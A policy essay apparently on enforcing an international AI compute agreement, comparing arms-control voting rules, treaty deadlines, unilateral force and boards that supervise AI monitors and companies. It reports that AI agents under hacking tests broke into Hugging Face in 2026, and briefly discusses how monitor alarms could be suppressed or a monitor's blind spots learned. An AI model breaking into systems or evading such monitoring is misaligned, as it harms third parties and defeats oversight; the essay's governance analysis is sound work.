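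Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

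If a state considered attacking a data centre as a form of enforcement, such a rule would prevent an AI system from launching the strike by itself. But the human involved would presumably belong to the attacking state's own armed forces, and the rule as Bessent described it gives no other government a say.

The leaders announced no major breakthrough in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, although China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's government objected to the tighter restrictions.

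Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, according to VOA. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

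## What happens when the parties do not agree

Governments with such different views would often fail to agree about a suspect, so an enforcement system needs rules for what happens to the suspect in the meantime.

As with operating licences, a deadlock can leave a suspect's chips running or keep them off, depending on the default. If the default is to leave them running, an ally of the suspect can veto enforcement. If the default is to keep them off until every state agrees to restore them, an enemy of the suspect can use its veto to keep an innocent company shut down indefinitely.

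### Voting to act and voting to stop

In a *reverse vote*, an action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. If stopping it takes m of n votes, then n − m + 1 members can ensure it goes ahead by not voting against it. On a council of five where three votes stop an action, that takes three members.

Under an ordinary 3-of-5 rule, a suspension needs three votes in favor, while under the reverse rule it goes ahead unless three members vote to stop it. The two rules give the same result if every member votes yes or no, but not always when members abstain, stay away or miss the deadline. Suppose two states want a suspension, one opposes it and two abstain to avoid offending anybody. The suspension fails under the ordinary rule because it is one vote short, but goes ahead under the reverse rule because only one state voted to stop it. The choice of default matters most when many members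 want to avoid taking sides, which is common when the suspect is powerful.

### Two rules for ordering an inspection

Two arms control treaties set opposite defaults for whether an inspection goes ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO, 2023) requires at least 30 of the 51 council members to approve an on-site inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a "challenge inspection" proceed unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it within 12 hours.

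| | Test ban treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the council | 51 | 41 |
| Votes that decide | 30 to approve | 31 to stop |
| Members who can secure an inspection | 30 | 11 |
| Time to decide | 96 hours | 12 hours |
| Effect of an abstention | Counts against the inspection | Counts for the inspection |
| Grounds for refusing | Any | The request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention |

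Neither treaty lets the accuser or the suspect vote, but the number of votes required stays the same without them. If both sit on the chemical weapons council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if nine of them do not.

Suppose a guilty state has 20 allies on the test ban council that always vote against inspecting it, and each of the other 31 members approves a justified inspection with probability 0.9. The request then has only a 17% chance of getting the 30 votes it needs, and with 22 allies against it, it has no chance. On the chemical weapons council, the same 20 allies would need 11 more votes to stop the inspection.

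The reverse vote gives an innocent state less protection, and much of the danger comes from the 12-hour limit. Suppose a request is baseless, and each of the 41 members would have a 90% chance of voting to stop it. If all of them vote in time, the chance that they stop it is 99.8%. If each has a 20% chance of not getting instructions from its capital within 12 hours, the chance of stopping the request falls to 38%.

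The test ban treaty also changes what happens by default as an inspection proceeds. Starting an inspection takes 30 votes. The inspectors report within 25 days of approval and then carry on unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to stop them. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a majority in favour. If the inspectors recommend ending the inspection, it ends unless two thirds of the council object. An AI coalition could copy this pattern by requiring fresh approval before inspectors open a company's model files, but letting them keep reading power meters unless the council objects.

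A state that makes an abusive inspection request under the test ban treaty may have to pay the costs, and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections or serve on the council. These penalties would be even more useful under a reverse vote, where fewer members have to agree with the accuser.

Test ban inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request, which would leave one day before the training run in the invented case reached the coalition's ceiling. Chemical weapons inspectors could arrive much sooner, since the suspect is entitled to only 12 hours' notice, but they might then wait outside the site. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a student note in a law journal, explains that the suspect may reject the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site and propose another. If 72 hours of negotiation at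 the suspect's boundary fail, the suspect's boundary becomes final. This default favours the suspect, unlike the council's, which favours the accuser. The suspect could draw the boundary so widely that inspectors don't know which building to search.

### Why nobody has tested either rule

Nobody can request an inspection under the test ban treaty because it has never come into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

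The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, but OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that no member had ever requested a challenge inspection. Members had instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

Members still preferred milder steps in 2026. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, complained in February that they had answered Russia's use of chemical weapons only with statements, requests for clarification and a diplomatic snub. In March, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain sent Russia a formal request for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, within the ten days the convention allows, and France followed up with a letter in May.

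The student note gives several reasons for this reluctance. An accuser may have to reveal how its spies learned of the breach. The accused may demand a retaliatory inspection. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of innocence. Members also disagree about whether an accuser must exhaust all consultation before seeking an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must, while the European Union maintains that it need not.

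Practical obstacles add to the delay. According to the OPCW, 51 of its 193 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors by May 2025, and only 51 had given permanent clearance for unscheduled flights.

There is no evidence on whether 12 hours is long enough to stop an abusive request, or whether a powerful suspect would admit inspectors after losing the vote. The rule may have deterred some breaches, but nobody can count them. The record does show a gap in the design. A reverse vote prevents a council from blocking a request, but it cannot make anyone submit one. An AI coalition could let its technical body start the procedure whenever the monitor's evidence meets an agreed standard. No government would then have to accuse another, although those that control the monitor would gain influence over who is inspected.

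### The Iran sanctions snapback

States have used a reverse vote against a country's nuclear programme. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its allies feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council.

Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, the Council would vote on whether to continue sanctions relief instead of whether to restore sanctions. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. If the Council didn't pass a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the sanctions from six earlier resolutions would return automatically. Russia could still veto that resolution, but its veto would bring the sanctions back. The right to start this procedure,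 known as the *snapback*, was to expire on 18 October 2025.

The design protected Britain and France from a Russian veto and also let either of them restore penalties alone, by sending the notification and then vetoing the resolution that would have kept the relief. Penalties had previously required nine votes and the consent of the five permanent members. Russia and China accepted this change in advance, presumably because the new power was limited. It could only restore penalties the Council had already approved, it required 30 days' warning, and it expired after ten years.

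The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the Iran nuclear deal, by notifying the Security Council that Iran was violating the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members replied that a state outside the deal had no right to send the notification. The Council never voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and nearly every other government ignored Washington's announcement that they were back.

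On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, sent their own notification. By then Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. The three countries offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the two sides could not agree on terms.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. Only Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, while nine members voted against and two abstained. The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. Under the ordinary rule, Russia and China could have blocked them whatever the other 13 members wanted.

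Russia and China declared the procedure invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped steps in its process for settling disputes. On 18 October, they joined Iran in a letter to the UN stating that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions had expired. The European Union put its matching sanctions back in force the day after the UN measures returned, and Japan and Turkey also acted against Iranian organisations and individuals. The restored resolutions provided for a committee and a panel of experts to oversee the sanctions. Russia and China opposed reviving either body, and at the end of 2025 the panel still had no members.

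The snapback therefore prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it didn't secure the cooperation needed to apply them. It didn't bring the inspectors back either. In November, Iran ended an agreement on resuming inspections that it had reached with the IAEA two months earlier.

The 2020 and 2025 disputes were both about who could start the procedure and what had to happen first. An AI agreement should define those conditions precisely enough for a neutral body to confirm them within hours. It could also rely less than sanctions do on governments recognising the decision. If a suspect's chips need licences signed by other states, the chips stop working when the licences expire, even if the suspect's government rejects the vote. The 30-day wait would have to be shortened, because the run in the invented case could be completed four times in that period.

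### Obstruction in trade and budget disputes

Until 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required every member's consent. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so blocking a ruling became practically impossible.

Appointing the appeal judges still required ordinary consensus. The United States, which accused the judges of exceeding their powers, began blocking all appointments in 2017, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new case. A government that loses a case can now suspend the ruling by appealing, because the ruling has no effect while the appeal is pending and there are not enough judges to hear it. Losing governments have therefore recovered much of the veto they gave up. A coalition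 that protects its enforcement decisions with a reverse vote should also apply one to appointments, budgets and renewals, for example by keeping each official in post until the council agrees on a successor.

The European Union (EU) adopted reverse majority voting in 2011 for fines on eurozone governments with excessive deficits. A fine recommended by the European Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. In July 2016, EU finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had failed to take effective action on their deficits. The Commission could have proposed fines of up to 0.2% of each country's output, but it recommended zero, and the governments accepted this. The EU has never fined a country for an excessive deficit. The reverse vote made a proposed fine hard to stop, so the political pressure fell on the Commission, which had to propose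 it. The head of an AI inspectorate would face the same pressure before sending a superpower's case to the council.

### Deadlines in the two treaty drafts

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to prevent deadlock with a series of deadlines.

| Decision in the book draft | Time allowed | What happens when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit by the Director-General | 30 days | The change lapses unless the council has approved it |
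| Search for consensus on a rule change | 24 hours | The council votes, and a majority of those present and voting decides |
| Review of a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | 30 days | The run counts as approved |
| Access to a suspected site | 24 hours | The article sets no automatic penalty |
| Reply to another state's complaint | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain | The accuser can take the complaint to the council |

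The Director-General can use the emergency power to change the compute ceilings, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of banned research when inaction "poses a security risk". The power can be used to loosen these rules as well as tighten them. A Director-General might claim that one state urgently needed a stronger model to defend itself against an attack, and raise the ceiling for 30 days. In that time, the 1,600 chips in the invented case could complete four runs at the old ceiling, or one run four times as large. The model from the larger run would still exist after the emergency change lapsed. Allowing the Director-General only to tighten limits would remove this danger, and a mistaken restriction would end after a month. The article should also bar the Director-General from reissuing the same change on day 31, which it currently does not do.

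A majority of those present and voting can be small. If ten of the 15 members attend and four abstain, four votes are enough to make a new limit permanent.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the Director-General a similar 30-day power, but the United States and China can each veto its use. This amounts to a reverse vote in which one vote stops the action. It saves time when both governments are content or distracted, but doesn't help when one objects. The book draft therefore exposes a superpower to hostile majorities, while the two-member council lets a superpower end an emergency restriction on its own training run the same day.

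Approval by silence protects companies from an agency that never answers. But the agency can extend its review as often as it likes by giving notice, so only a complete failure to respond counts as consent. Even an overworked agency can easily send a notice unless its computers are down, so an attacker who wanted a run approved would have a reason to bring them down. A state in the treaty can appeal excessive delays to the Director-General or the council, but the draft sets no deadline for deciding the appeal.

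The 24 hours before inspectors enter a site may also be too long. The book draft allows officials to watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they leave. These measures suit a chemical plant better than a data centre, because a company can send a model abroad by cable. At 10 gigabits per second, a one-terabyte model file would take about 13 minutes to send. Inspectors would need the power to restrict the site's outside connections from the moment the council calls the inspection.

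### The Hugging Face intrusion

These deadlines can be compared with the timeline of a real attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |

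The dates come from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, and from press coverage of it.

The attack was over within three days, less than the 96 hours the test ban treaty allows for deciding on an inspection. Even if someone had convened the council as the attack began, the book draft's 24-hour search for consensus would have lasted at least a third of the attack.

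But no council would have known what to vote on. Three days passed between the end of the attack and its disclosure, and another four before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A government that wanted to complain on 16 July could not have known which state to accuse or which data centre to inspect. Faster voting would not have shortened that week-long delay, though better logs and monitoring inside the company might have.

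A forbidden training run that lasts a week and draws megawatts of power should be easier to trace than the intrusion was. The case matters more for limits on what AI agents may do than for limits on training. When harm takes only days or hours, the operator of the chips has to be able to stop the chips before anyone outside has voted, and the council can only review that decision afterwards.

### Force on one state's evidence

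If all the deadlines pass and the council still can't agree, both drafts let a state take protective actions, up to bombing a data centre, on its own judgement. The book draft attaches conditions to this power. The attacking state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and when it will stop, as soon as security permits. It may not annex territory or try to change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions.

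Other wording makes the power broader than it first appears. The evidence must show that the target is trying to develop superintelligence, but under the draft's definitions, anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is presumed to have this aim. Credible evidence of an oversized training run would therefore be enough, even if the model was meant to forecast the weather. The attack must end when the technical body certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, but the attacker can also decide for itself that the threat has passed. The article on protective actions also doesn't prevent a state from attacking after the council has considered and rejected the same evidence.

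One argument for the power is that it pressures a suspect to admit inspectors. It also gives other members a reason to decide quickly, before one of them loses patience and uses it. The drafters add that states already have a right to self-defence under the UN Charter, so setting conditions and reviewing the action later is better than having no limits.

A council's vote means little if the losing side can bomb the site anyway, and only states with strong militaries could override the council this way. Letting states strike alone also makes a mistaken strike more likely, because one state's error is enough to cause it. Suppose five states could carry out a strike, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent site is building superintelligence. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The chance that a majority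 of at least three does is 0.008%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When any member of a group can act alone, the member who most overestimates the benefits of acting tends to make the decision.

The second case is stronger on the use of force. A threat to attack may speed up the council, but so would a licence that lapses or an inspection that goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and neither risks killing people by mistake. Arms control treaties operate without a clause like this. The strongest measures under the test ban treaty are suspending a violator's rights, recommending collective measures that comply with international law, and referring the matter to the UN. A state facing a real emergency would still have whatever right of self-defence international law gives it, even without a treaty that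 presumes the target's intent and calls on other states not to respond.

The drafters could keep some of the benefit by narrowing the clause. It could let a state acting alone impose sanctions or stop its own chip exports, but require a vote by states outside the dispute before any attack. It could also bar attacks on a site that a council has found compliant, unless new evidence emerges.

### Acting first and reviewing later

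An enforcement system can act before a vote if the council can undo the action afterwards. Otherwise, it should wait for explicit approval. Deciding which actions can be undone takes some care.

| Action | What a reversal cannot restore | Suitable default if the council disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving a site's logs | Almost nothing | Goes ahead |
| Suspending a licence for a few days | Lost business | Goes ahead, then ends on a fixed date |
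| Inspecting a site | Secrets the inspectors have seen | Goes ahead, with limits on what they may open |
| Raising the compute ceiling | A model trained in the meantime | Does not happen |
| Deleting a model or destroying chips | The model or the chips | Does not happen |
| Bombing a data centre | Lives, and possibly peace | Does not happen |

Raising a ceiling has a permanent effect once a site completes a model under the higher limit, even though the change looks administrative and easy to reverse. Restoring a guilty site's licence does too, if the site then finishes its run. If no other copy exists, deleting a suspicious model can usually wait, because inspectors can seal the files instead.

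For suspensions, the coalition could combine the two kinds of vote. The technical body would suspend a licence as soon as the evidence met an agreed standard, and a majority of the council could stop this within 24 hours. The suspension would end after seven days unless a majority voted to extend it. If the council deadlocked, the chips would stop for a week, long enough for an inspection, but the company could not be closed indefinitely. The seven days should begin only when inspectors gain access, so that the company cannot wait out the suspension by keeping them out.

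This would harm some innocent companies. In the earlier example of 1,000 innocent sites, two monitors with independent errors raised about 20 false alarms a week if either could trigger action. If each alarm led to a two-day suspension, the sites would together lose about 40 of their 7,000 operating days that week, or 0.6%. The coalition could compensate the companies from a common fund. Compensating a hospital that depended on one of the models would be harder, which is a reason to let approved models keep running during a suspension.

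Repeated short suspensions can have the same effect as a permanent one. A Director-General who suspended a rival's data centre for a week, restored it and suspended it again on the same evidence would drive away its customers without needing a vote. The coalition should require a majority vote for any second suspension within, say, six months, unless the monitor has found new evidence.

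## Boards that supervise the operators

A board supervises the people who run the system. It typically appoints and removes the head, sets the budget, approves the monitoring methods and reviews past decisions. It can therefore notice when a Director-General keeps suspending the same data centre, and replace one who won't stop. Someone has to do this, and it can't be done through votes on individual cases.

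Each of these powers can lead to control of the whole system. The head hires the analysts and decides which cases to pursue, so a head who needs a board member's vote to keep the job has a reason to drop a case against that member's ally, even without being asked.

A board can use the budget as a hidden veto. If it cut the money for rerunning samples of a company's work, the analysts could not confirm the monitor's reports, and officials would have little basis for a suspension. Russia opposed the OPCW's 2019 budget, which paid for the new team that names the perpetrators of chemical attacks, but was outvoted.

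A board that approves the monitor's methods can protect a company through a choice that seems technical. If the board told the monitor to examine only sites with more than 2,000 AI chips, the monitor would never look at the 1,600 chips in the invented case, even though nobody had voted to protect that company. Reviewing past decisions can also steer future ones. If the board reverses every suspension in one state and none in another, officials will learn to leave the first state alone.

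### The IAEA Board of Governors

The IAEA has the most developed board of this kind, with 35 member states. The outgoing board designates 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The leading nuclear powers therefore keep their seats year after year, which gives the board expertise but also lets them supervise the agency that inspects their allies.

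Each state has one vote and none has a veto. A finding that a state has broken its obligations needs a majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. The budget and the choice of Director General need two thirds. If all 35 states vote, it takes 18 to pass a finding, but only 12 to block the budget or a candidate. In March 2009, no candidate for Director General reached two thirds. Yukiya Amano won in July by 23 votes to 11, reaching two thirds only because one state abstained.

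The Board has no inspectors of its own. The secretariat, the staff under the Director General, visits the sites, analyses the samples and writes the reports. A government with a large intelligence service can compare those reports with its own information, but most members cannot.

### The finding against Iran

On 31 May 2025, the secretariat sent the members a highly critical report on Iran. On 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations, according to Reuters reporting in the Kyabram Free Press. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), opens by commending the secretariat's "professional, independent and impartial" work.

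The board members all had the same report but did not all vote the same way. UN Geneva (2025) gives the result of the June vote, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) give the results of two later votes.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in breach of its obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 |
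| 20 November 2025 | Iran must comply fully and account for its enriched uranium | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 9 September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the UN Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all three decisions. If each had needed two thirds of the whole Board, or 24 votes, none would have passed, and the last would have failed by one vote.

Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025) reports that Iran announced the new site on the day of the June vote. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its inspectors, and Iran then suspended cooperation. Any state that wants to justify force can use a public finding of breach, though the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack,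 which Israel had been preparing for months.

The finding did not send the case to the Security Council. That took a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains, and the Board waited almost 15 months to pass it. After a similar report in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran halt certain nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. This time the Arms Control Association considered action unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it. (The sanctions had already returned in 2025 through the snapback, which did not depend on the Board.)

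Iran cancelled its arrangement for resuming inspections in response to the resolution of November 2025. A year later, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, and it is uncertain what has happened to that uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites when the Board met on 19 November 2026.

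The Board could state that Iran was in breach, but it could not keep the inspectors in the country. A suspect that expects to be found in breach may shut the inspectors out, which leaves the board with less evidence for its next decision. An AI agreement could treat the loss of access as a breach in itself, so that the site's operating licence lapses without a new finding.

### How OpenAI's board lost control of its own decision

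Formally, OpenAI's board was far more powerful than the IAEA's. In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a business, and its directors answered to no shareholders. On 17 November that year, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors gave the staff and the public few details.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Within five days the directors had agreed to his return, and three of the four who had dismissed him lost their seats. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

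The directors had the legal right to replace the chief executive, but they had no way to run the company if its staff left. A board overseeing an AI monitor could be in the same position if only a few engineers understood the monitor and they were loyal to its head. The board would need a deputy who could take over at once, copies of the monitor's code and weights outside the head's control, and enough trained staff in other institutions to keep the monitor working.

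Staff resistance can also protect a system from its board. If a hostile majority dismissed an honest Director-General to stop an investigation, a threat of mass resignation might be the only remaining defence. The board should therefore be able to replace a few people quickly, but not the whole workforce. It should also give its reasons when it announces a dismissal, so that the staff can judge whether to accept the decision.

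### Company safety boards in 2026

The bodies described in this part and the next supervise companies that develop AI, and none supervises an enforcement system. They are still useful evidence because they have to control people who know much more about the technology than they do.

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's safety and security committee had powers that the company had promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware during its restructuring in October 2025. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. But in a September 2024 update on its safety practices, OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on their evaluations of major models. If the committee relies on those briefings,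 it may not learn that a release should be stopped.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the filing also gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would stop it.

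A company owned jointly by the seven founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, says Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no such power before the planned listing. But the Trust's governing agreement is not public, and loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

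A single vacancy can erase a majority on a board. According to loops, in early October the Trust had filled only three of the four seats it could fill on Anthropic's seven-seat board, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The Trust also had a vacancy. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that a trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Even if the prospect of a job never influenced him, the founders of an AI monitor would be wise to bar its board members from working for the organisations they oversee for several years after they leave.

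### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee.

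The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. On 3 December the White House announced dates for some of the steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date too. Each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

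On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more demanding promise to let *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, examine how the company trains, tests and uses its models. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Such access matters because some dangers arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and stands to gain from wider access, but its reasoning is sound. An enforcement board would have a similar problem if it saw only the monitor's finished reports and not the alarms analysts had closed.

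Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. In October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they do other significant business.

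OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, whichever account is right.

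An evaluator can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the company's decisions. A board could give the findings more influence by requiring the head to answer each warning in writing before proceeding.

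### Four designs for a board over AI monitors

A coalition that wants a board to supervise its AI monitor has to choose the board's members, how long they serve and what they may see.

A board made up only of states can stand up to a powerful company or an ambitious Director-General, because governments can pay for the system and punish those who defy it. If the board decides by majority, no government can take over the monitor alone. But states vote according to their alliances as well as the evidence. Under the IAEA's voting rules, a suspect and 11 allies on the board could not stop a finding against the suspect, but they could block the budget that paid for the investigation. The coalition could weaken that threat by letting last year's budget continue until the board agrees on a new one.

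Independent experts on a board answer to no government, so they are less likely than state representatives to trade a finding about a data centre for a concession on tariffs. They can tell when a proposed change would stop the monitoring system from detecting breaches. But a state may ignore a board on which it has no representative, and experts can delay action by asking for more tests while a training run continues. Experts are also scarce. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and experts drawn from a few such organisations might all share the same mistaken assumptions. A coalition could let experts choose the methods and decide whether a breach occurred, and leave budgets and penalties to states.

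**Staggered terms, with removal only for cause,** slow a takeover of the board. If a board has nine members with three-year terms and three seats come up each year, a bloc that wins control of appointments fills three seats in the first year and has a majority only after the second. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, companies once used staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers, and Anthropic plans staggered three-year terms for its directors once most of its founders have left.

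Limiting removal to serious misconduct or incapacity protects members, and the head, from punishment for an unwelcome finding. In April 2002 the United States persuaded the OPCW's members to dismiss its Director-General, José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. It accused him of mismanagement. Bustani believed he had angered the United States by trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, a step that would have sent inspectors there a year before the American invasion. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but his successor was already in office.

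To prevent such a case, a court would have to rule before a removal took effect, but in the meantime a corrupt head could keep shielding an ally. The board could suspend the head for a month while the court decides, and a deputy chosen in advance could take over. Staggered terms also protect bad members, because if a bloc captures the board, the others need two rounds of appointments to win it back. If members must leave when their terms end, a state can empty the board by blocking appointments, as happened at the WTO.

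The board needs direct access to the raw evidence, because if it reads only summaries it cannot detect what the secretariat leaves out. Suppose the monitor raises 1,000 alarms in a year, and analysts improperly close five of them to protect a friendly company. If the board's own staff re-examine 50 alarms chosen at random, they have a 23% chance of including at least one of the five. If they re-examine 200, the chance is 67%. The right to see the evidence is therefore of little use unless the board has enough staff to examine it, and those staff should not depend on the head for their pay.

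Giving the board access to the evidence also creates risks. A company that fears for its trade secrets may fight every request for data, and a board that insists on repeating the analysts' work could take longer than the week needed to finish a training run. A member state could study the evidence to learn what the monitor misses, then use that knowledge to hide its own training runs. To reduce these risks, the board could let its staff read the files only in a secure room, keep members out of cases that involve their own country, and do most of its re-examination after the chips have stopped.
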